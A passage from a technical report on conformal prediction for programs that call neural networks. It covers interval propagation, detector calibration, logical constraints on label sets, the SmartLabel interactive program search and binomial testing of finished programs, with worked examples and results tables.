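To add intervals, the program adds their lower ends and their upper ends separately. The digits above become [3, 3], [5, 5] and [7, 9], and their sum is [15, 17]. Because [7, 9] includes 8, this sum includes 16, which the prediction sets had excluded. A description may contain extra values, but it must contain every value in the set it describes.

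Each operation in the program needs a version that works on descriptions. If the true inputs lie in the input descriptions, the true result must lie in the output description. Adding two intervals by adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends meets this requirement.

This requirement also extends coverage from the network to the program. If the network's prediction set for an image contains the true label, the first operation receives a description that contains its true input, so its result contains the true result. The same holds for every later operation, up to the output. These steps involve no probability, so the program's set can miss the true output only if a network's set misses the true label. If that happens on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the program also fails on at most a fraction ε. If the program makes several network calls, ε has to be divided among them, as in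 Bastani's programs.

The extra values can accumulate. Suppose a person's centre lies between pixels 280 and 320, and a program adds the number of people up to pixel 300 to the number of people beyond it. Each count could be 0 or 1, so the computed total is [0, 2]. The true total is 1, but the intervals don't record that both counts concern the same person.

### Lists with objects that may not be there

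A detector may be unsure whether an object exists, what it is, and where it is. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore describe each detection by a set of categories, an interval for each coordinate of its centre, and a flag marking the object as certainly or possibly present.

In their photograph for the people-counting program, the detector's description contains five people, two certain and three possible. One certain person and two possible ones are within 300 pixels of the left edge. With made-up horizontal positions, the list might look like this:

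| Object | Category | Horizontal position | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | person | 120–140 | certainly |
| B | person | 60–90 | possibly |
| C | person | 210–240 | possibly |
| D | person | 450–480 | certainly |
| E | person | 600–620 | possibly |

The table represents every list that contains A and D, plus any selection of B, C and E, with each position within its interval. The following rules for the program's three operations meet the requirement.

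- **Filter** tests its condition on each description. If the condition is certain to fail, the object goes. If it is certain to hold, the object stays as it is. If it could go either way, the object stays but is now only possibly present. Here the filter removes D and E.
- **Map** applies its function to each object and leaves the mark alone. A, B and C each become 1.
- **Sum** adds the interval of each certain object. A possible object may be absent, so its interval has to include 0.

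The count is therefore [1, 1] + [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [1, 3], which contains the true count of 2. If A's position had been 280–320, or its category set had been "person or dog", the filter would have marked A as a possible object, and the count would have been [0, 3].

### Calibrating a detector that misses objects

A description of a list covers the true list if each true object can be paired with its own entry, whose categories and intervals contain it, and no certain entry is left over. One way to calibrate such descriptions with the threshold rule is to control how cautious they are with a single parameter t. As t rises, fewer detections count as certain, more low-scoring ones count as possible, and the intervals get wider. Each change makes coverage easier, so raising t never causes a new failure. For each calibration photograph, z is the lowest t at which the description covers the true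 list, and the rule picks t from these values as before.

This recovers a person whom the detector reports with a score of 0.1, because a high enough t includes that detection as a possible object. It doesn't help with a person whom the detector doesn't report at any score. In that case z is infinite and the photograph counts as a failure at every setting, unless another detection's interval grows wide enough to include the missing person.

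With 1,000 calibration photographs, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule permits up to 84 photographs in which the detector completely misses something. If there are more, no finite t qualifies, and the only safe description is one that allows any list. An engineer should therefore remove the detector's usual score cut-off before calibrating, so that even its weakest detections are available.

Missed objects are also a problem for methods that calibrate individual boxes. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* shows two failures caused by a missing prediction. In one of them, the missed object is a statue that counts as a person.

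### Calibrating the output directly

An engineer can also build a prediction set for a program's output directly, without passing intervals through the code. For each calibration image, the engineer runs the program once on the true labels and once on the network's labels, and takes the distance between the two outputs as z. The threshold rule then gives a margin, and the prediction set is the computed output plus or minus that margin. In the people-counting example, the computed count is 1, so a margin of 1 would give the direct interval [0, 2].

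As with any calibration of a whole program, classifier errors that don't change the program's output don't widen the margin. The drawback is that the margin is the same for every image, so a photograph of one person on an empty beach gets as wide an interval as a photograph of a crowd.

For outputs that aren't numbers, Ramalingam and colleagues use a much cruder score, which is 1 for the computed output and 0 for every other possible output. With a threshold on this score, the program either always returns just its computed answer or always returns every possible answer. When an output has both numeric and non-numeric parts, such as a position and a category, they calibrate each part separately and combine the results.

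### Combining the two intervals

The propagated interval in the example is [1, 3] and the direct interval is [0, 2]. If both contain the true count, so does their intersection, [1, 2], which is smaller than either.

By the union bound, the direct interval's error level ε₀ and the propagated interval's error level ε₁ have to share the allowed error:

ε₀ + ε₁ ≤ ε.

Each interval is then wider than it would be if it used all of ε. If the two intervals do not overlap, at least one does not contain the true count, and the program can return "unknown" instead of an empty set.

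A program can also intersect intervals partway through its computation. Suppose it reports whether more than two people are near the left edge. The propagated count [1, 3] allows both "yes" and "no". If the program first intersects this count with the direct interval, the result is [1, 2], which gives only "no", the correct answer. Calibrating only the final answer could not have used the count in this way.

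Ramalingam and colleagues do this at every intermediate point, and each point needs its own share of ε. Equal shares are the simplest choice. They suggest giving larger shares to the predictors that produce smaller sets, and find that adjusting the balance between direct and propagated intervals is usually enough.

### When the program is not known in advance

Every new program needs its own direct calibration, so a company that offers customers a calibrated detector cannot provide direct intervals for queries it has never seen. It can only provide propagated intervals, which can be much wider.

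Calibrating the detector, rather than each query's answer directly, has an advantage when there are many queries. If the detector's description covers the true list for a photograph, the propagated answers to every query about that photograph are correct. Ten directly calibrated intervals with an error level of 5% each could fail on ten non-overlapping sets of photographs, and half of all photographs would then have at least one wrong answer.

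An engineer can also calibrate the known parts of a program directly and use propagation to connect them to a module that somebody else supplies later.

### Loops

In a program without loops or branches, every calibration example goes through every operation. In a loop, some examples leave early. Ramalingam and colleagues use a program that reads digits until it finds one above 5:

```
k = 0
v = 0
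while v ≤ 5:
    v = read_digit(images[k])
    k = k + 1
```

Suppose the new list shows 3 and 9, and there are two calibration lists, one showing 7 and 2 and the other showing 4, 8 and 1. Two calibration lists are far too few for a guarantee, but they are enough to illustrate the method.

1. Every list enters the loop, because v starts at 0. Both calibration lists help to calibrate the first reading, which gives [3, 6] for the new list.
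2. The first calibration list leaves the loop, since its first digit is 7. The second continues. (The paper's explanation swaps the two lists.)
3. For the new list, v could be above 5 or not, so the method follows both possibilities. It calibrates a second reading using only the calibration list that is still in the loop, and gets [8, 9].
4. Now v is certainly above 5, so the loop ends. The output is the smallest interval that contains both results, [3, 9].

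The true output is 9. It is valid to use only the calibration lists still in the loop because each list follows the path determined by its true labels. If the new list's true path reaches a given reading, the new list comes from the same distribution as the calibration lists that also reached it. If its true path stops earlier, that reading cannot affect the true output.

The interval is wider than necessary. The loop can end only when v is above 5, so the first reading could have contributed 6 but not 3, 4 or 5. A more careful analysis would return [6, 9].

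The number of passes isn't known beforehand, so each pass gets half of the remaining allowed error: ε/2, then ε/4, then ε/8, and so on. The total never exceeds ε, however long the loop runs, and the guarantee holds for any program that is certain to terminate. But with ε = 0.1, the fourth pass gets only 0.00625, and at δ = 0.05 the threshold rule needs at least 478 examples to meet that limit. If 60% of digits are 5 or lower, only about 432 of 2,000 calibration lists reach the fourth pass, so from then on the safe prediction set is all ten digits.

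An implication guarantee would be less demanding here, because a list that never reaches the fourth pass cannot fail on it and so can count as a success. All 2,000 lists then count towards the fourth threshold, and the rule permits six errors.

### Results on digits

Ramalingam and colleagues tested ten programs on lists of four to ten MNIST digits, with ε = 0.1. They made the task harder by adding random black and white pixels to about 80% of the images. They drew 2,000 calibration lists from 2,000 of the 10,000 test images, and 5,000 test lists from the other 8,000. They repeated the experiment with 25 random splits, using the PAC version of conformal prediction.

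The table shows the average number of values in the prediction set.

| Program | Direct | Propagated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16.5 | 31.4 | 16.6 |
| Sum of digits below 7 | 13.0 | 34.5 | 12.5 |
| Largest digit | 7.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Number of digits below 6 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Number of 2s | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Number of digits between 3 and 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Largest sum of two digits | 15.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 |
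| Largest difference between two digits | 9.0 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| Sum of the first k digits, with k read from an image | 50.3 | 78.3 | 42.2 |
| Sum until a digit exceeds 5 | 81.8 | 99.2 | 49.2 |

Average coverage was above the required 90% for every program, at 93% to 99% for the direct and combined sets and at least 99% for the propagated sets. The combined sets were the smallest for every program except the plain sum. On average, the direct sets were 1.23 times as large as the combined sets. For the propagated sets, the paper gives a ratio of 1.52, but the average of the ten ratios in its results is 1.73.

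Many of these sets are too large to use. The largest difference between two digits has ten possible values, and the combined set contains 7.6 of these on average. The propagated set contains 9.9, so it rules out almost nothing. The combined set is smaller than the direct one here mainly because the intersection removes impossible values. For example, if the computed difference is 8 and the margin is 4, the direct interval is [4, 12], which includes 10, 11 and 12 even though two digits can differ by at most 9. An engineer could remove these values without using any of the allowed error.

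The results are worst for the last program. If a list has at most ten digits, the sum is at most 54 (nine 5s and a 9), so there are 55 possible outputs. The propagated interval contains 99 values on average, more than the number of possible outputs, because the intervals don't account for the fact that the loop continues only after a digit of 5 or less. Even the combined set, with 49 values, rules out very little.

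Filtering causes a similar loss. Removing digits can only lower a sum, yet the propagated set for the sum of digits below 7 is larger than the one for the plain sum. A digit described as [4, 9] may or may not pass the filter, so its contribution ranges from 0 to 9. If the filter also narrowed the interval to the values that pass, the range would be 0 to 6.

The sets are large partly because the images are noisy. Over the eight programs without loops, the combined sets averaged 7.9 values at the noise level used above and 4.4 with no added noise. The propagated sets were the smallest on clean images, averaging 4.2 values. When nearly every digit has just one plausible label, little uncertainty enters the program, so it is better to use all of ε for propagation.

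Propagation also leaves much of the allowed error unused. When the required coverage fell from 95% to 70%, the average direct set shrank from 11.5 values to 5.0, but the average propagated set shrank only from 14.9 to 12.3 and still had 99% coverage. For a list of ten digits, an overall error level of 0.1 allows only 0.01 for each reading. With 2,000 calibration images and δ = 0.05, the rule then permits 12 errors, so the sets must contain the true digit for more than 99% of these noisy images.

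The 2,000 calibration lists are built from the same 2,000 images, so each image appears in several lists and the lists are not independent. The proof for the direct intervals therefore doesn't strictly apply, although the measured coverage shows no harm from this.

The tests also compared intervals with exact sets of possible values. Converting the prediction set {1, 7} to an interval from 1 to 7 adds five digits that were not in the set. Exact sets avoid this, but they made the output only about 1% smaller and took nearly six times as long to run. The difference in size was larger when there was less noise. All running times were below 4 milliseconds, so exact sets seem the better option with a good classifier and short lists.

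### Results on photographs

On COCO photographs, the propagated sets did much better than the direct ones. All the programs in this table count objects.

| What the program counts | Direct | Propagated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 64.9 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Objects within 100 pixels of the left edge | 16.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Objects within 100 pixels of the top edge | 10.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| People within 100 pixels of a car | 132.4 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
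| The same, but only people to the left of the car | 66.6 | 21.2 | 18.0 |

The direct intervals are so wide because every photograph gets the same margin. The count of all objects needs a margin of about 32 either way to cover crowded photographs. A photograph with two detected objects then gets an interval from −30 to 34. The propagated interval for the same photograph depends only on its own doubtful detections and may contain only two or three values.

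A better score would probably help the direct method. For networks that predict numbers, Ramalingam and colleagues mention dividing the error by an estimate of its usual size, so the margin varies between inputs. An engineer could do the same with counts, for example by letting the margin grow with the number of detections.

Because the direct intervals are so wide, intersecting them with the propagated intervals rarely removes anything, but computing them still uses part of ε. The combined sets were therefore 2% to 3% larger than the propagated ones for simple counts. They were 11% to 15% smaller for counts of people on a particular side of a car, because a few photographs had very wide propagated intervals that the direct intervals narrowed.

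These few photographs also distort the averages. For people near a car, the propagated set had 21.9 values on average, with a standard deviation of 69.9. Set sizes cannot be negative, so a spread this large means that most photographs had sets well below the average size and a few had sets with hundreds of values. The program may count person-car pairs, in which case ten possible people and ten possible cars could add up to a hundred to the count.

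The direct sets covered the true count for 92% to 94% of photographs, and the propagated sets covered it for at least 99%. The propagated sets had higher coverage partly because calibrating whole lists counts a missed object as a failure even if it is far from the edge that the query concerns.

### A set or an "unknown"

A program that returns sets can become one that abstains by answering when the set has one member and returning "unknown" otherwise. Its failure rate is still at most ε, because it gives a wrong answer only when the set does not contain the true output.

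This way of building an abstaining program wastes some of the allowed error, though. Suppose an image shows a 4 and the classifier returns the set {1, 7}. The set counts as an error because it omits 4, but a program that returned "unknown" for the same image would not have made an error. Bastani's rule counts only the wrong answers that the program gives, so the program can often answer for more images at the same ε.

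A set of possible answers is more useful than "unknown" when the user has a further question. If a city wants to find photographs with at least one person near the left edge, a count of [1, 2] is enough to show that a photograph matches. Someone searching a collection can also get two lists of results, one of certain matches and one of possible matches. If the sets are correct, the first list contains only real matches, and the two lists together contain all of them. The user then needs to check only the possible matches by hand.

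When a program that must act on a single number receives a set of possible answers, it still has to choose one from the set. A program that orders one meal for each person in a photograph cannot order between 1 and 40 meals, so an interval that wide is no more useful to it than the answer "unknown".

### Tighter sets for object detectors

Research on conformal object detection mostly concerns the boxes that detectors draw around objects. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes three versions. The simplest pools the calibration errors of boxes from all categories. The second calibrates each category separately, so categories located accurately don't need the wide margins of difficult ones. The third produces a set of categories together with intervals for the box. It uses RAPS for the categories, a method whose score favours small label sets and which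 can also rule out empty ones.

When each category has its own margin, the program must choose a margin without knowing the true category. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions a two-step method by Timans and colleagues that handles uncertainty in both the category and the position. If the first step narrows the category to "person or bicycle", a box margin wide enough for both is safe.

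Programs that use only an object's centre could benefit from calibrating the centre itself. If a detector puts a person's left edge ten pixels too far left and the right edge ten pixels too far right, the horizontal centre is still correct, but an interval for the centre derived from the two edges would include both errors. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* confirms that conformal methods, unless reformulated, give different results when a box is described by two corners than when it is described by its centre and size, even though the two descriptions are equivalent.

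These guarantees often apply to single boxes, but a program needs one for the whole list. If the margin misses 5% of boxes and photographs contain seven objects on average, up to 35% of photographs could have at least one wrong box. The category guarantee in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* is also narrower than is ideal for a program, because it mainly concerns the predicted box nearest to each true one. Another box may have the correct category but a less precise location.

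Better boxes would help most with conditions such as "within 100 pixels of a car", where a wide interval makes many objects doubtful. They would not help with the count of all objects, which does not depend on position. The propagated set for that count had 6.9 values on average, which corresponds to about six objects per photograph that may or may not be there. Only a better way to decide which of them are there can make the set smaller.

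## Using logic and user answers to shrink the sets

When a program builds a prediction set for each label separately, it ignores what one label implies about another. Suppose a receipt shows two handwritten digits and their printed total, 11. The classifier returns {3, 5} for the first digit and {6, 8} for the second, which allows four pairs:

| Pair | Total |
|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 9 |
| 3 and 8 | 11 |
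| 5 and 6 | 11 |
| 5 and 8 | 13 |

Only two pairs add up to 11, so the program can drop the other two. This doesn't shrink either digit's own set, because each of the four digits still appears in one of the remaining pairs. The program benefits only if it keeps track of pairs. If it then multiplies the two digits, for example, it has two possible products (24 and 30) instead of four.

### Removing impossible combinations

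Dropping the impossible pairs does not change coverage, because the true pair adds up to 11 and is never dropped. The only assumption is that the true labels satisfy the constraint. If 1% of receipts have a wrong total, coverage falls by at most one percentage point.

Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, make this argument for images that can have several labels at once. Their constraint is a logical formula that every correct labelling satisfies, such as "an image labelled dachshund is also labelled dog". They use the term "semantic filtering" for removing label combinations that violate the formula.

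Checking one combination is quick, but 20 labels that can each be present or absent have about a million combinations. Ledaguenel and colleagues therefore score each combination by multiplying the network's probabilities for the individual labels. These products add up to 1 over all combinations, so fewer than 100 combinations can score above 0.01. The threshold is set on the calibration set as usual, so the guarantee holds even if the labels are not independent. But an inaccurate network needs a very low threshold, and the list of combinations above it can still be long.

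Filtering can also leave an empty set. Suppose the first digit on the receipt scores 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "5", and the second scores 0.7 for "6" and 0.3 for "8". The most likely pair is 3 and 6, with probability 0.42. If the threshold is 0.3, the set contains only this pair, and the filter removes it because its total is 9. The program can then return "unknown", as it can when two intervals do not overlap.

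Ledaguenel and colleagues also describe semantic conditioning, which applies the constraint before calibration. It gives impossible pairs a probability of zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. Here, the pair 5 and 6 rises from 0.28 to 0.61, and the pair 3 and 8 from 0.18 to 0.39. The engineer then calibrates the threshold on the rescaled probabilities. The method suits networks trained with the constraint built in, whose original probabilities are often uninformative by themselves. However, rescaling requires the total probability of all allowed combinations, which takes too long to compute for some formulas.

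### Checking the labels against the output

Most programs have no printed total to check against. But an engineer can calibrate a prediction set for the output directly, as the previous section described, and use that set as the constraint. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, do this with a method called COCOCO. It applies to systems that recognize several features of an input, such as two digits, and derive an output from them by a fixed rule, such as "output = first digit + second digit". The method has four steps:

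1. Calibrate a set of outputs with error level ε₀.
2. Calibrate a set for each label and form all combinations. If there are k labels, each gets an error level of ε₁/k.
3. Drop every output that none of these combinations produces.
4. Drop every combination whose output is not in the set from step 1.

Suppose we have the four pairs above without the printed total, and the output set is {9, 11, 12}. Step 3 drops 12 because no pair adds up to it. Step 4 drops the pair (5, 8) because its sum, 13, is not in the output set. This leaves two outputs and three pairs.

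Repeating steps 3 and 4 would change nothing, since every remaining pair has its total in the remaining output set and every remaining total is produced by a remaining pair. Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that the method removes only what consistency requires. Ramalingam and colleagues had already narrowed the output set by intersecting direct and propagated sets, so only step 4, which narrows the labels, is new.

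If the sets from steps 1 and 2 both contain the truth and the rule is correct, the truth survives both removals. By the union bound, this happens with probability at least

1 − ε₀ − ε₁.

This limit applies to the outputs and to the label combinations. With both error levels at 10%, it guarantees 80% coverage for each. An engineer who wants 90% coverage needs stricter error levels, such as 5% each.

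### Measured coverage and set sizes

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the method with both error levels at 10%, using a fifth of the test data for calibration and averaging over ten runs. The table shows the label sets for three image tasks before and after step 4. Step 4 does not change the output sets.

| Task | Label combinations, before → after | Their coverage, before → after | Outputs | Output coverage |
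|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 → 2.9 | 91% → 83% | 1.6 | 88% |
| Objects with attributes | 6.3 → 5.9 | 92% → 84% | 1.2 | 89% |
| Pairs of digits | 100 → 12.1 | 100% → 90% | 1.6 | 90% |

In the X-ray task, the labels are four findings, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung, and the output is the number of findings present. The revised sets have about half as many combinations as the original ones, but they cover the truth eight percentage points less often. Part of the reduction therefore comes from accepting more errors. A fairer test would lower the original sets' coverage to 83% as well and then compare the sizes.

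The digit task shows a different limitation. The network learned from the sums alone, without digit labels. A network trained this way can get the sums right while misreading the digits. For instance, if 3s and 5s only ever appeared together, it could swap them without changing any sum. In this test, the network gave the right sum for 72% of inputs but the right pair of digits for only 13%. The calibrated digit sets had to allow all 100 pairs, so they contained no information. The 12 pairs left after step 4 are those whose sum is in the output set.

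The object task uses an incomplete rule. Its attributes do not distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks, so the true attributes do not always determine the true output. If they lead to the true output with probability r, the guarantee for outputs falls to (1 − ε₁)r − ε₀. The paper gives r as 0.8, which guarantees only 62% coverage. However, the measured coverage of 89% is too high for that value. The label sets contained the truth 92% of the time, so r = 0.8 would limit output coverage to about 82% (0.8 × 0.92 + 0.08). Perhaps the tested version keeps both "dog" and "horse" when the attributes fit both, which would raise r.

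### Choosing the size of the sets first

A doctor may prefer to say how many possibilities she is willing to consider and then learn how reliable a set of that size is. Bortolotti and colleagues offer a variant for this, based on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for the true label, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε. For a candidate label with score s, where a high score means a poor fit, and calibration scores s₁ to sₙ, they use

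E = (n + 1)s / (s₁ + … + sₙ + s).

The set contains the candidates whose e-value is below 1/ε. For a combination of labels, the method averages their e-values. This average also has an expected value of at most 1 for the true combination, so the method doesn't need to divide ε₁ among the labels.

But more labels still make a combination harder to rule out. Suppose one of the four findings in a combination is implausible, and the other three have e-values near zero. At ε₁ = 0.1, the average reaches 10 only if the implausible finding has an e-value of about 40.

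On the X-rays, the researchers asked for averages of at most two outputs and five combinations. The sets averaged 1.8 and 3.6, with coverage of 91% and 89%. The paper compares this coverage with theoretical targets of 82% and 77%, but those targets apply to the output and label sets before they are checked against each other. The guarantee for the final sets is only 59%, because the two error levels, 18% and 23%, must be added, giving 41%.

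### Finding the program a user has in mind

A user's answers can also serve as constraints. Barnaby and colleagues use them in a tool called SmartLabel, which helps non-programmers edit or search large collections of images. The user gives the desired result for a few images, and the tool looks for a program that produces those results.

One recognition error can make an ordinary search of this kind discard the right program. In the earlier baseball example, the user supplies three crops, but the right program produces only two because the detector misses the middle player's bat. The search therefore discards the program, and later examples cannot restore it. Bastani's search avoids this by running candidate programs on true labels, but the photos here are unlabelled.

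SmartLabel runs each candidate program on prediction sets. If the sets allow for a bat next to the middle player, the right program has two possible results, one with two crops and one with three. The user's three crops match the second result, so SmartLabel keeps the program. It discards a program only if none of the possible results matches what the user wants.

This also lets many wrong programs stay. In the ledger described at the start of this report, the prediction sets for the four digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The user wants to count the amounts above five and says that the count for this ledger is 2. Here are four candidate programs:

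| The program counts digits that are | Possible results | If the second digit is 0 | If the second digit is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| From 3 to 7 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

All four programs could return 2, so the tool has to ask a question. If it asks for the second digit, the answer "0" eliminates one program and "8" eliminates two. If it asks for the third digit and the answer is "9", all four programs remain. SmartLabel picks the question that eliminates the most programs under the least helpful answer, so it asks for the second digit.

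The user says the digit is a 0. The tool reruns the programs with {0} in place of {0, 8}, and the program that counts 7s and 8s can no longer return 2. Barnaby and colleagues use the term constrained conformal evaluation for running a program on prediction sets subject to all the user's answers so far. Three programs remain, so the tool continues and can ask for another label or for the desired result on another ledger. It stops when no further answer could distinguish between the remaining programs on any input in the collection.

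The user's desired result also narrows the prediction sets, much as the printed total did on the receipt. Suppose a candidate program multiplies the first two digits and adds the third, the user wants 16, and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 4} and {6, 7, 8}. The product is at most 8, so the third digit must be 8. The product must then also be 8, so the first two digits are 2 and 4, which leaves one of the 12 combinations. This conclusion holds only if the candidate is the right program, so the tool has to repeat the reasoning for each candidate. The reasoning saves time because the tool can rule out most combinations without running the program on them. SmartLabel averaged 5.5 seconds per question with this shortcut and 11.2 seconds without it.

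### Results with simulated users

Barnaby and colleagues tested SmartLabel on 112 tasks in three domains: editing photos, searching for photos, and arithmetic on digits photographed in natural scenes. A search started with two examples and about 1,500 candidate programs on average. A script, rather than a real person, answered each question with the correct label or result. The researchers ran every task five times with different starting examples.

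They compared the tool with two earlier methods, SampleSy and LearnSy, which also choose their questions carefully but treat the network's labels as correct. A task counts as solved if the returned program gives the same results as the intended one on the whole collection when both receive the true labels.

| Domain | Tasks | SmartLabel | SampleSy | LearnSy | Questions asked by SmartLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
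| Photo editing | 37 | 95.7% | 70.3% | 58.9% | 5.0 |
| Photo search | 25 | 99.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 6.4 |
| Digit arithmetic | 50 | 100% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 4.0 |
| All | 112 | 98.4% | 65.0% | 58.0% | 4.9 |

The earlier methods failed on over 40% of digit tasks even though only 13% of the lists contained a misread digit. A single misread list among the examples can eliminate the right program. If a search uses four lists and errors are independent, the chance that the classifier reads all four correctly is 0.87⁴, or about 57%. More than half of the photos contained an error, but many of these errors involve objects the program doesn't use.

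SmartLabel needed an average of 94 questions when it chose them at random, 7.9 when it used the network's scores to estimate which question would eliminate the most programs on average, and 4.9 when it used the worst-case rule. The researchers attribute the score-based method's worse result compared with the worst-case rule to networks that are sometimes confidently wrong, which leads the tool to ask unhelpful questions.

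### What the search guarantees

Barnaby and colleagues prove that SmartLabel finds a program equivalent to the intended one for the given collection if the intended program is among the initial candidates, the user answers correctly, and the prediction sets contain the true labels.

This guarantee covers only which program the user gets, not how often that program's output will be right. For example, the right program for the baseball picture still leaves out the middle player. The guarantees of Ramalingam and colleagues and of Bortolotti and colleagues apply to the output of an already chosen program on a new image. A user who wants both kinds of guarantee has to find the program first and then calibrate its output.

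The condition about prediction sets is the difficult one to meet. Conformal prediction limits the probability that one set misses its true label, but a search relies on many sets. Suppose the search uses seven examples, each a list of four digits. If each of the 28 sets has a 5% chance of missing the true digit, independently of the others, the chance that all 28 contain the true digit is about 24%. The search may still keep the intended program after a miss, because some digits don't affect the program's result, but this isn't guaranteed.

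By the union bound, an error level of 0.05/28 per digit would ensure that all 28 sets are right with 95% probability. At a calibration risk of 5%, the threshold rule then needs at least 1,677 calibration digits. This guarantee holds only if someone chooses the seven lists in advance. SmartLabel uses the prediction sets to decide what to ask, so the lists it picks may have more misses than randomly chosen ones. For the guarantee to hold whatever SmartLabel asks, the error level has to cover every list in the collection. The digit tests had 100 lists per task. At four digits per list, the error level would have to cover 400 digits, which would raise the minimum to about 24,000 calibration digits. An easier solution is to have the user label every digit in the example lists, so that the search no longer depends on prediction sets for those lists.

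A miss in a list that the tool never asks about does less damage. It can make two different programs look equivalent, so that the search stops too early and returns the wrong one. But the two programs give the same result on every input whose sets contain the true labels, so the returned program can be wrong only on inputs with a miss.

In the tests, nine of the 560 runs failed. Two ran out of time, and in the other seven, for some input, the intended program's possible results did not include the correct one. All seven succeeded after the researchers raised the confidence level of the prediction sets. A real user might not know that a search had gone wrong, and so would have no reason to raise the confidence level.

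Judging from the success rates, all nine failures were in the two photo domains. There, the researchers had no good labelled calibration set and used the network's own predictions instead, which cannot by itself guarantee coverage of the true labels. The photo sets were also small, averaging 1.1 to 1.2 answers for yes-or-no questions, while the digit sets averaged 2.5 labels, which may be one reason no digit search failed. The overall failure rate was low, but it comes from repeated runs on the same few collections, so it may not carry over to other photo albums.

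### Programs that call a vision-language model

Some image programs send questions such as "Is this person holding a bat?" to a vision-language model. Barnaby and colleagues suggest, as future work, extending their method to systems in which a language model calls other tools.

In principle, the threshold rule can calibrate such answers like any other labels, but the questions asked in practice would have to resemble those in the calibration set. That is a problem if each user writes new questions.

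The scores also have to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the Qwen model's scores did not. At 55.6% accuracy, the model would make about 222 errors on 500 calibration questions, but the rule permits only 16 at ε = δ = 0.05. With scores like these, a program would have to return several possible answers to nearly every question to get down to 16 errors.

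## Testing the finished program, and what happens when the images change

An engineer can estimate how often a program fails by running the finished program on fresh labelled inputs and counting the failures, without combining guarantees for its parts. The result applies only to inputs like the ones she tested, and every guarantee described so far has the same limit.

### An upper limit from a count of failures

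Bastani's program for adding three digits failed on 1.8% of its test lists. If the 5,000 test images made 1,666 lists of three, that is about 30 failures. The true failure rate could be higher, because the test lists may by chance have been easy ones. The exact binomial upper bound limits how much higher. It is the smallest failure rate θ for which

Σ (from i = 0 to 30) C(1666, i) θⁱ (1 − θ)¹⁶⁶⁶⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05.

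The left-hand side is the probability of seeing 30 failures or fewer. The solution is θ ≈ 2.4%. At that rate, 1,666 lists contain about 40 failures on average, and only one test in twenty has 30 or fewer. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the program fails on at most about 2.4% of lists, which is a tighter bound than the 5% from the composed guarantee.

This is called the Clopper-Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that the threshold rule applies this bound. The rule picks the least cautious threshold for which the upper bound, computed on the calibration images, is at most ε. For the same 30 failures, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of 4.8%.

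The test gives a lower figure than composition because it counts actual failures instead of adding up the errors allowed for each call.

A test can also put an upper bound on the error rate among the program's answers alone. For example, the program that finds people near a car got four or five of its roughly 149 answers wrong. Even if it was five, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 7% of its answers are wrong.

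### Bastani's verification procedure

An appendix to Bastani's paper turns the count into a yes-or-no check. The procedure takes a program whose thresholds are already set, n labelled examples and a risk δ. The program contains m requirements, such as "if the image shows a person, report one", each with its own error level ε. For each requirement, the procedure does the following:

1. It counts the examples that violate the requirement. For a conditional guarantee, it uses only the relevant examples, such as images with people.
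2. It finds the largest k for which the binomial sum from the threshold rule is at most δ/m.
3. It rejects the program if there are more than k violations, or if there are too few examples for any k.

If a requirement's true failure rate exceeds ε, the procedure accepts that requirement with probability below δ/m. By the union bound, the probability that it approves a program with any such requirement is below δ. The proof is simpler than the one for the threshold rule because these examples aren't used to choose anything.

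To test a whole program, one can treat "the output is right or unknown" as its only requirement, so m = 1. With 1,666 lists and ε = δ = 0.05, the program can fail on at most k = 68 lists. The adding program fails on 30, so it passes easily.

A program with a tightly set threshold may fail the check even though it meets its error level. Suppose an engineer calibrates a detector on 500 images and tests it on another 500, again at ε = δ = 0.05. The threshold is the 17th largest z in the calibration set. The detector passes if at most 16 test images have a larger z, that is, if the 17th largest z in the test set is no larger than the 17th largest in the calibration set. Both sets are random samples of the same size, so if there are no ties, the chance of passing is exactly one half.

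With 1,000 test images, the chance rises to about 70%. Bastani had the same problem with a program that recommends drug doses. He calibrated it on 1,000 patients, and the check failed with 500, 1,000 and 1,500 test patients but succeeded with 2,000.

### What whole-program testing costs

The engineer needs the true output for every test input. If people have labelled each digit, she can compute the true output of any program that works on those digits. If they recorded only the digits' sums, she needs new labels to test a program that finds the largest digit.

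Even with complete labels, she has to test every program separately, whereas she can reuse thresholds for single calls. The 2.4% limit for sums of three doesn't apply to sums of four, or to the same program with a new classifier. Long lists also use up the test images quickly, because 5,000 digits make only 500 lists of ten.

Trying many programs on the same test set makes the results too optimistic. Suppose an engineer tests 20 programs, each of which fails on just over 5% of lists. Each program has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and she will probably deploy one that passed. She can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which lowers the permitted number of failures from 68 to 58. She has to count every version she tried, including programs she repaired after they failed on the same images.

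### When the images change

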